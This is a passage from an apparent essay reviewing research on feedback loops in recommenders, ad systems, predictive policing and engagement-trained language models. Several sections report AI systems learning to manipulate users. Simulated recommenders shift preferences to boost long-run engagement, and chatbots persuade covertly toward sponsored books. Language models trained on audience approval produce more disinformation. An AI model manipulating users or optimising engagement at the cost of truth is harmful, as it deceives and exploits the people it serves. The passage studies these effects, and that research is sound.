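Drift alone can have large effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign against late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep, but only for a randomly chosen group. In the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

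Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it, and that it showed them more once the campaign supplied the missing data. Later changes in the users' feeds fit this explanation, although the experiment randomised the campaign and not the recommender's learning. If this explanation is right, the campaign worked as exploration and ended a case of lock-in. It improved the recommender's estimates but worsened the problem the platform wanted to reduce.

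### How an outer training loop exposes a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, examines when a system goes from changing its own inputs as a side effect to seeking to change them. The paper calls such changes auto-induced distributional shift. A click predictor, for example, can become more accurate by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. It has an incentive to drive them away whenever doing so would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

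One of their test environments is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should therefore defect. Cooperation is the warning sign, because the agent gives up reward now to improve its future situation.

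Agents with ordinary training defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation then often spread. Each agent still learned only from the current round, but an agent that was cooperating had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tended to score higher and be copied. Larger populations and more frequent replacement strengthened the effect.

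Cooperation can also arise without an outer loop. 10 of 30 agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, came to cooperate most of the time, even though the researchers gave future rewards no weight. This happened only when the agents started from a specially prepared state.

The same paper simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see visit more often. These effects are built into the simulation, so users change no matter what the recommender does. Adding the outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, however, the outer loop increased the change in interests when accuracy was above 60% and reduced it when accuracy was lower.

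As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner changes its users for a later benefit, the next learner receives that benefit instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. Swapping did not work in the news simulation, where the copies develop differently and the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

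A later paper, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), ran the news simulation with 100 random seeds and found that, in the end, preferences changed more with swapping than without it. Swapping slowed learning at first, which also slowed the change in preferences, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulation is enough to change their tastes.

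Kasirzadeh and Evans make a different objection, that small networks with population-based training do not represent the most advanced recommenders, which use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can train a recommender on its total reward over many steps, which makes the incentive to influence users obvious.

### Recommenders that learn to change preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested such training on simulated users. The simulation represents each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also tend to adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy.

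The researchers trained one recommender on immediate engagement and another on long-run engagement. They then valued the items users chose by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender.

| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed | Total |
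|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-run training produced 31% more engagement, but the chosen items had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. The recommender trained on immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

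The penalty adds the second and third scores to the training objective with equal weight. It reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%. The high total is unsurprising, because the recommender was trained on that total. In a harder test, it was trained on simulated users learned from past choices, since a real company cannot observe preferences directly. The true total was still 15.52. But the learned user model was less reliable for auditing recommenders. It gave an unpenalised recommender a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, which understated the harm.

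Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed of 30 recommendations. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make users more partisan. The recommender learned to test this user's reactions for roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but raised the user's interest in left-wing articles, and showed those in the second half. It did not do this to centrists, whose preferences it could not change in the simulation.

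A crude alternative earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticking with the most successful one. Manipulation therefore added little reward in this simulation, but repeated training still produced it.

In both studies, the researchers wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The results show that a learning system can find and use a way to influence users if one exists, but they don't estimate how strong that influence is in real people.

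### Rankers that predict only the next click

One objection is that many deployed rankers, including the ad engines described earlier, predict only the next click. Their calculations leave out future readers, so these rankers can drift into a feedback loop but cannot optimise for it.

Defenders of this view reply that companies also choose between versions of a ranker, and that this choice is an outer loop. Suppose version A of a news page has a steady click-through rate of 2%. Version B starts at 1.9% but gradually accustoms readers to sensational headlines, which adds 0.05 percentage points each week. In a two-week test, A wins with an average of 2% against B's 1.925%. In an eight-week test, B wins with an average of 2.075%. The longer test selects the version that changes readers, even though neither version contains an instruction to change them.

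Google has measured effects of this kind. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a test that gives the same new version to two groups. One group keeps it for the whole test, while the other is drawn at random each day from users who normally see the old version. Any difference between the groups shows how the new version has changed the users who kept it.

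The daily selection works like context swapping on a live website. In a group selected this way, version B in the example would stay near 1.9% because its readers would arrive without the new habit, and it would lose no matter how long the test ran. Google used the comparison for the opposite purpose, to give lasting changes in users more weight in its decisions.

Those decisions went against showing more ads. In studies that usually lasted about three months, users became more or less willing to click ads depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines quality by an ad's relevance and by the page it leads to. In 2011 Google changed its auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

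This is good evidence that long tests can select for changes in users, but here the selection favoured fewer, better ads. It is weaker evidence about type size, because the Google team found the effects of interface changes much harder to model than those of ad quality.

In a shorter test, a version has less time to change its users in ways that improve its results. Kohavi and colleagues recommend measures that respond within a week or two. Companies can also measure the combined effect of many tests by keeping a group of users out of all of them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how platforms such as Facebook do this while running thousands of tests a day.

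The argument about outer loops is therefore sound in principle, and simulations support it, but none of these companies' accounts describes a version that won because it made users easier to influence. The objection applies to fewer systems than it once did, since some large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommenders.

### Changing the objective

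If the objective rewards prominence, engineers can charge for it. Suppose the font optimiser loses one percentage point of CTR for every 12 points of type. For a headline with a CTR of q at 12 points and a price of k, the best size is

12 × (q / 2k)² points.

The three headlines in the first table then get 9.7, 14.5 and 20.3 points, the same sizes that blind retraining gave them. The low-gain loop had been setting sizes as if prominence were penalised. At 14.5 points, the middle headline gets 36% fewer clicks than it would at 36 points.

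The price is hard to set. Halving it quadruples the best size, which would return the middle headline to the cap. If clicks rose at least in proportion to size, as one estimate from print advertising implies, a fixed price per point would push each headline to either the smallest or the largest size allowed. A charge on size alone also doesn't limit prominence gained through colour or wording. Bing takes a broader approach, weighing revenue against measures such as sessions per user, which can capture some of the harm from any form of prominence.

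Another remedy is to score the system on something it cannot influence, such as each headline's CTR at 12 points. The system would then not be rewarded for using larger type, but the score would also not show which headlines should be larger.

Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to users' preferences. Their path-specific objective counts the reward a system would earn if its actions had no effect on a chosen part of the world. In their illustration, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with the path-specific objective earns reward as if the person had stayed in place, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

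In the news simulation, this method slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It could not stop the change, because even random recommendations altered preferences. Outside a simulation, the method needs assumptions that experiments generally cannot check, because they cannot isolate such effects over more than one step.

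Freezing a user's preferences at their starting point is simpler but can leave the system out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who independently develops an interest in politics but still sees little about it.

A penalty on induced change is more flexible, because the system can still respond to new preferences. But it reduces engagement somewhat and requires a judgement about which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues treat preferences as safe if they are close to the initial ones, or to those that would develop under a random feed. They accept that this will also penalise some harmless changes.

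Engineers can instead limit how many steps ahead the system optimises. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a man called Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it converts him, and each later one scores +100. Converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps, but a one-step horizon excludes the later gains that make it so.

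However, a shorter horizon can create incentives for other kinds of influence, and a recommender with a short horizon can still drift. Shortening the horizon also hides harm that appears slowly. Google needed months to see how poor ads affected users, so a strict limit on the horizon would have removed the evidence for showing fewer of them.

The 2024 paper compares eight ways of defining a good objective when preferences can change. Each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, in many cases to the point where doing nothing is the only acceptable action.

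*Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a problem would remain even with a perfect objective, because a system must learn what users value from their reactions, and some items provoke reactions more often than others of equal value. If a system needs ten reactions to judge an item, it must show an item with a 50% reaction rate about 20 times and one with a 10% rate about 100 times.

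Dai and colleagues studied algorithms whose average performance approaches that of always showing the best single item. When an item provokes more reactions, some of these algorithms show it more often, some less often and some about equally often. Two systems with the same well-chosen objective could therefore give controversial posts very different amounts of exposure while they learn.

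## Do such loops run away or settle?

A loop can do harm without running away, and many loops settle on their own. In the font model, the outcome depended on whether the loop gain was below one. Real systems also contain slower forces, such as users who stop looking at ads and advertisers who lower their bids. A runaway therefore requires several conditions at once:

1. The system's output changes the quantity that the system measures, as larger type changes a headline's CTR.
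2. The change goes in the same direction, so a higher prediction leads to a higher measurement.
3. The loop gain is at least one throughout the range in which the system operates.
4. No opposing force is strong and fast enough to stop the growth first.
5. Nobody corrects the estimate with an independent measurement, such as each headline's CTR at a standard size.

Lock-in requires less. With a slightly wrong click curve, a weaker item can keep the top position indefinitely even though nothing grows.

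### Where a loop can close

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe a learning system as a chain. A person arrives, the system records some facts about them, a model makes a prediction, and a decision follows. The person's response then becomes training data. The decision can feed back into the chain at five places. To compare these five loops, the researchers simulated a recommender that decides whether to show one item to each of 1,000 users. The users belong to two groups, and in most of the tests one group is more interested in the item.

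| Loop | What the decision changes | Example on a news site | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Readers who dislike the page leave | The less interested group falls from 504 users to 89 and stays there |
| Individual | People's actual interests | Readers come to like the topics they see | Interests polarise, then stop changing |
| Feature | What the system records about people | A reader's click history depends on what the site showed | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappears |
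| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The site learns only about headlines it shows | Errors vanish quickly for the more interested group and slowly for the other |
| Outcome | The response the system is predicting | Larger type brings more clicks | Predictions end about 0.2 above one group's true interest and 0.2 below the other's, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The font-size example is an outcome loop. It closes only if the site uses the resulting clicks again, for instance in retraining.

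All five simulated loops settled. Two made the system more accurate, and the other three settled in a state that misrepresented people or changed them. Pagan and colleagues point out that reinforcing feedback does not necessarily make a system unstable, because the system can settle if the effect levels off. In their simulation, some levelling off was inevitable because neither interest nor the probability of a click can exceed one.

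### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to such shifts by retraining, and the theory gives conditions under which repeated retraining comes to rest. It relies on three definitions:

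- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.
- A stable point is a model that is the best one for the data it produces. Retraining it returns the same model.
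- An optimal point is a model with the lowest possible error when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Their one-variable example is a biased coin, but the same equations fit a news site that predicts whether readers will open a football story. Half the readers are fans. The site predicts that a fan will open the story with probability ½ + θ and that anyone else will do so with probability ½ − θ. It makes the story more prominent for the readers it expects to open it. The true probability for fans is therefore ½ + μ + εθ, where μ is their natural interest and εθ is the effect of the prediction. For other readers it is ½ − μ − εθ. Retraining on these data gives:

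next θ = μ + εθ

The loop gain is ε. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, θ rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles at μ / (1 − ε), or about 0.143. The site then correctly predicts that 64.3% of fans will open the story.

The optimal point is higher than this stable point, at μ / (1 − 2ε), or 0.25. There the site predicts that 75% of fans will open the story, but only 67.5% do. The average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because the exaggerated prediction makes the two groups behave more differently, which makes each reader easier to predict. Retraining does not reach the optimal point because it treats each round's data as fixed. A system that minimised its error over the data its own predictions would produce could lower that error by influencing readers.

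The general theorem concerns any model whose loss, the measure of its error, is smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount, γ. Smoothness means that its slope changes by at most β when the data or the parameters change by one unit. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. The failures include cycles as well as growth. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

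*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, describes the condition as a guarantee that disappears when an assumption fails. Without that guarantee, a loop may still settle, because the actual gain may be well below its upper limit. A loop can also settle on a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and retraining converges to the model with the highest error on its own data.

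The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company uses it. It therefore describes only the fast loop and not slower ones, such as users gradually learning to ignore ads.

Veprikov and colleagues allow the process to change over time and track how the distribution of a model's prediction errors changes from round to round. Their main theorem assumes that this distribution fits under a fixed curve that a factor, ψ, squeezes or stretches in each round. The errors shrink to zero if ψ grows without limit and spread without limit if ψ falls to zero. For example, if the errors start with a standard deviation of 5 and ψ equals the round number, the standard deviation is 0.5 in round 10.

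In this theory, shrinking errors are the sign of a reinforcing loop, although they usually suggest a good model. A model in such a loop learns from data that contain its own predictions, so its predictions match the data more and more closely, and an engineer who monitored only accuracy would see steady improvement.

The researchers tested the theorem by fitting linear models to 2,000 artificial records, replacing some of the true values with predictions, and retraining. When predictions replaced every value exactly, the errors vanished. When the predictions carried random noise with three times the variance of the model's own errors, the errors spread. They stayed about the same when predictions replaced only one value in ten, with less noise. That result fits the fifth condition for a runaway, because most of the new data came from outside the loop. In most of the other combinations, the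 errors either vanished or spread. These experiments confirm that the theorem can describe a loop, but two artificial data sets can't show how often real systems behave this way.

### The urn model of police patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and those crimes enter the records. The model has one officer, two areas and an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B:

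1. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to that area, and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's crime rate.
3. If that happens, add another ball of the same colour.

If the two crime rates are equal, the share of patrols that goes to area A settles at a random level, which depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This is lock-in, because the records never show that the areas have the same crime rate.

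If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, because visits to B produce slightly more new balls, which lead to more visits. The theorem doesn't specify how fast this happens, and it can be very slow. If both colours start with the same number of balls and grow at their average rates, B gets only about two-thirds of the patrols by the time A's balls have multiplied a thousandfold.

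Loops run away faster when the underlying differences are larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, that area's share of patrols in the urn model moved towards 100%.

Residents also report crimes, and these reports enter the records wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the 10% and 11% example. B's proportional share is 52.4%, so including reports reduces the runaway to an error of about one percentage point. But this calculation assumes that reports reflect true crime rates and do not depend on where police patrol. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, the problem seemed to persist even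 with many reported crimes.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some discovered crimes. After each discovery, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if its colour differs from the first. If A receives 90% of patrols, the program discards about 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. With this correction, the urn converged to the true proportions in their simulations. The correction works the same way as inverse-propensity weighting.

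The policing model differs from advertising in two ways. Its goal is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime, whereas the goal in advertising is usually to send all traffic to the better of two ads. An engine that shows only its top-ranked ad also stops exploring, while the urn model continues to explore because it can always draw a ball of the losing colour.

### Simulated recommenders and the Music Lab

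Simulations of recommenders have given conflicting results on whether popular items keep gaining popularity. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) simulated users with no preferences, so that any trend had to come from the recommender. They trained one recommender on about a million film ratings and had each simulated user choose 150 times at random from its suggestions. The first suggestions were much more popular than the films in the users' histories. After that, popularity declined for almost every user.

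A large recommender in commercial use behaved similarly. Each simulated user began with one random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. The first recommendation was on average 33.5 percentile points higher, but after 50 steps the average was still at about the 83rd percentile. The popularity of recommended items rose after the first step for about 41% of users, although the average trend was slightly downward.

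A jump followed by a plateau is not a runaway, but Yao and colleagues did not retrain the recommenders during these runs, so they tested only the loop through each user's history. They also cite earlier work by Fleder and Hosanagar, and by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, which found that popular items became even more popular over time and recommendations became less varied.

The Music Lab experiment tested reinforcement on real people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many people in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads,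 so any differences between the worlds came from chance and from visitors influencing one another.

Downloads were more unequal in these worlds than among visitors who saw no counts, and different songs won in different worlds. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th of 48 among the visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Appeal still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

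The researchers ran the experiment in two versions. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and both the inequality and the unpredictability increased. The second version is close to the ad example, since past success made a song more prominent. The experiment is strong evidence that prominence can decide which of several similar items wins, but weaker evidence of a runaway, because the songs shared a limited number of downloads and visitors had little opportunity to tire of the winners.

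### Users who ignore ads or leave

The best-documented opposing force is a change Google found in users' willingness to click ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien call a fall in this willingness "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

*Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an analysis by the writer Gwern, quotes Google's account of how sightedness developed after the cuts to its mobile search ads. Google extended one of the changes to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. The CTR in each group rose immediately, then kept rising as users learned that the remaining ads were better. Gwern reads the published graph as showing a total increase of at most about 20%. Google found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on how often they came to search.

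Ad blindness opposes some loops more than others. If a publisher makes every ad more prominent, blindness lowers every ad's CTR and counteracts the growth. But when a loop favours one ad over a rival, blindness reduces the clicks on both and may leave the gap between them unchanged.

Users can also leave. Gwern tested this in 2017 by turning a banner ad on and off in randomly chosen two-day blocks over 288 days. *Banner Ads Considered Harmful* reports that the ads reduced total traffic by an estimated 9.7%, with an implied loss of 14% if the roughly 60% of visitors who used ad blockers had also seen them. Gwern had been willing to accept a loss of about 3% and removed the ads. The experiment covered one personal website. The page used the date on each visitor's computer, so visitors in other time zones saw ads on days when the banner was supposed to be off. Gwern corrected for this using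 records of how many ads had appeared.

Gwern also summarises a much larger experiment by Huang and colleagues at Pandora, a music-streaming company. It varied the number of audio ads for 34 million listeners over 21 months. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Only 18% of the decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service, and the rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all.

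The most recent evidence suggests that this force can be weak. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension hid most ads, cutting the share of ads in what they saw by 82%. Over six weeks, their active time rose by only 6%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis. The effect remained small over 19 weeks. The researchers also cite a separate nine-year experiment on Facebook that found a similarly weak response.

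For another group, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced many of them with ads that Facebook had chosen for other people. These users immediately clicked on fewer ads. Their time on Facebook did not change significantly in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks it was 13% lower than in a comparison group. Users therefore seemed to care more about the relevance of ads than about their number. They may do little to stop a loop that increases the number of ads, but may resist more strongly if it makes ads less relevant, although that resistance may take months to appear.

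The replacement test also gives a rough measurement of loop gain in a working system. The replacement ads were 11% further from users' demographics on the researchers' measure of distance. Facebook's software responded to these users' later behaviour, and the ads it selected for them became 1.5% more distant. Because the extension kept replacing the ads, this change could not feed back into the system again. Dividing 1.5 by 11 gives a gain of about 0.14, far below one. This figure applies to ad targeting, not to ad size or position, and the distance measure uses only five demographic traits.

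### Advertisers who change their bids

Ad engines have an opposing force that news sites lack, because advertisers pay for each click. Suppose larger type brings an ad 22% more clicks but no more sales. Each click is then worth about 18% less to the advertiser. If the advertiser cuts its bid by 18%, the ad's rank-score returns to its original level, and the extra clicks no longer help the ad keep its place. But an advertiser who rarely checks its sales may overpay for a long time before cutting its bid.

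Bottou and colleagues worked out how a publisher could predict such reactions to a small change without waiting for them. They assume that each advertiser has already adjusted its bid until one more click costs exactly what it is worth. The method then has four steps:

1. Use small random variations in the auction to estimate how clicks and costs would respond to slightly different bids and settings.
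2. Infer from the current bids what a click is worth to each advertiser.
3. For the proposed change, calculate the new bids at which the last click would again cost what it is worth.
4. Add the effect of the new bids to the direct effect of the change.

Suppose there is only one advertiser. Raising the reserve price by 1% would increase the publisher's revenue by 0.5% if bids stayed the same, but would also make the last click 0.4% more expensive. If a 1% lower bid makes the last click 0.8% cheaper, the advertiser will lower its bid by 0.5% to offset the increase. If each 1% cut in the bid reduces revenue by 0.6%, this cut reduces it by 0.3%. The publisher therefore ends up gaining 0.2% instead of 0.5%.

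In a real auction, each advertiser's costs depend on everyone else's bids, so the publisher has to solve a system of equations, one for each advertiser. This is feasible because the change is small, which makes the equations linear. The method compares one equilibrium with another nearby, so it can't predict the effects of a large redesign or describe what happens while bids are still moving. It also depends on advertisers knowing what their clicks are worth.

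### Where simulations and field studies disagree

Simulated loops often go to extremes, but most field studies find modest effects. For example, correcting for position bias had a limited effect at Zalando, as did better placement in the Dutch newspapers.

Simulations usually leave out the forces that would end the growth. Simulated users rarely get bored or learn about products elsewhere, and no engineer intervenes when the results look odd. The Music Lab involved real people and still produced strong reinforcement, but it resembled a simulation in that the bands were unknown and nobody corrected the download counts for their own influence on listeners' choices.

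Field studies have the opposite weakness. Researchers can study only systems that companies have kept running, and a company would probably have repaired or withdrawn one that had visibly run away. Many field studies also start long after a loop has settled. An effect that is small by then could have been large earlier, just as the loop may have caused much of a headline's size even if the headline has stopped growing.

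### Why short tests miss slow forces

Companies decide most changes with A/B tests, which usually measure the fast part of a loop. Suppose a more prominent ad format immediately raises clicks by 10%, but ad blindness eventually takes away 15 percentage points, with 8% of the remaining loss occurring each week. A two-week test shows a gain of 7.7%, and a six-week test still shows 4.1%. The gain disappears after about 13 weeks, and in the long run clicks are 5% lower than before the change. A company that tested each new format for two weeks could adopt a series of formats that each eventually reduce clicks.

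Such a delay occurred in the replacement test on Facebook, which would have missed the loss of time if it had ended after six weeks. Collis, presenting the nine-year Facebook experiment, also favours long tests because users can take a while to adjust their behaviour.

Even a longer test can miss some effects. When a website assigns individual visitors to different versions, it can miss effects that spread from one visitor to another. Gwern randomised days instead of visitors for this reason, since a reader who dislikes the ads may not share a page, and the lost visitors would never appear in either group. A small test can also miss advertisers' reactions. If a new format appears on 1% of pages, it barely changes an advertiser's total spending, so the advertiser has no reason to adjust its bids until the company releases the format to everyone.

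## Do language models trained or run on engagement show the same loop?

Unlike a font module, which can change only a headline's appearance, a language model can change its wording. It can make the tone more urgent, add a promise, flatter the reader or describe rival products less favourably. Any of these changes may attract clicks, as larger type does. Engineers can cap type at 36 points, but these changes are harder to limit because qualities such as flattery have no comparable unit of measurement.

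Readers' reactions can reach the model by two routes. Engineers can train the model on reactions to its text, which changes the model itself. Alternatively, the model stays the same, but its context (the material it works from while it runs) includes its earlier text or other models' text. This second loop can complete a cycle within minutes, but its effect may disappear when the model restarts without that text.

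### How strongly wording moves people

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared placement with wording. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so about 20% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book by chance.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
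|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Placement made little difference, while persuasive wording nearly tripled the share. The labels had no statistically significant effect. The persuading chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and often attached caveats to the others. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added these caveats. This resembles making one headline stand out by shrinking the others, though the result is a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

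The experiment measured how strongly readers respond to wording, which corresponds to the exponent a in the font model. It had no feedback loop, because each reader had only one session and the researchers told the chatbot what to promote.

Users can counteract some of this steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models whose operator had nudged them towards sponsored products. The most effective of four short user requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the ten open-source models, and to zero in the two OpenAI models. A table gives each option the same format, as a site might set every headline in 12-point type.

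### Training on past clicks at Facebook

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text. An advertiser types one version, the tool suggests others, and the advertiser picks up to five to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained a model for this tool, AdLlama, to write text that people click:

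1. They collected past ads that had run with several texts but the same image, title and targeting.
2. In each pair of texts, they marked the one with the higher CTR as better.
3. They trained a reward model on these pairs, so that it could score any ad text.
4. They used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama's text score higher, with one penalty for departing too far from the original model and another for length.

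Comparing texts that shared an image kept the image's appeal from affecting the score. The length penalty was necessary because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Length thus had the same role as font size, and the engineers penalised it, as Pinterest's engineers did with tall ads.

From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues ran a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 American advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Some advertisers received AdLlama, and the others received a model trained only to imitate well-written ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from giving it more variations to choose from.

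Jiang and colleagues reported results for clicks, impressions, ads and variations. They call CTR a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to provide a clear signal. They did not report whether the ads became less accurate or whether people who clicked were glad they had. The design would also have hidden any growth in ad blindness. Because they randomised advertisers rather than users, the same person could see ads from both groups, and a user who grew tired of pushy wording might have clicked less on both.

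AdLlama learned in one pass from past ads, not from clicks on the ads it generated. Jiang and colleagues compare the training to a single round of reinforcement learning on old data. They suggest adding the results of generated ads in later rounds, which would complete the feedback loop.

### Side effects of competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for side effects that the Facebook test left out. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, election statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each chose between two versions of a text. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the versions that most of the audience preferred.

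In the variant shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, and the last two columns show how many texts contained the harm.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
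| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across all the checks, harm rose in nine cases out of ten, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78.

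The paper's headline "7.5% engagement boost" refers to a 57.5% win rate, which is 7.5 points above 50%. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. The link between success and harm is weaker when both figures come from the same model and training method. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts won more often while containing less disinformation.

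The gains with simulated audiences also appeared in one check with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

In this experiment, too, the models trained only once, on text from their untrained versions. El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but they could have observed one only by letting rival models retrain in response to each other.

### What repeated rounds of training add

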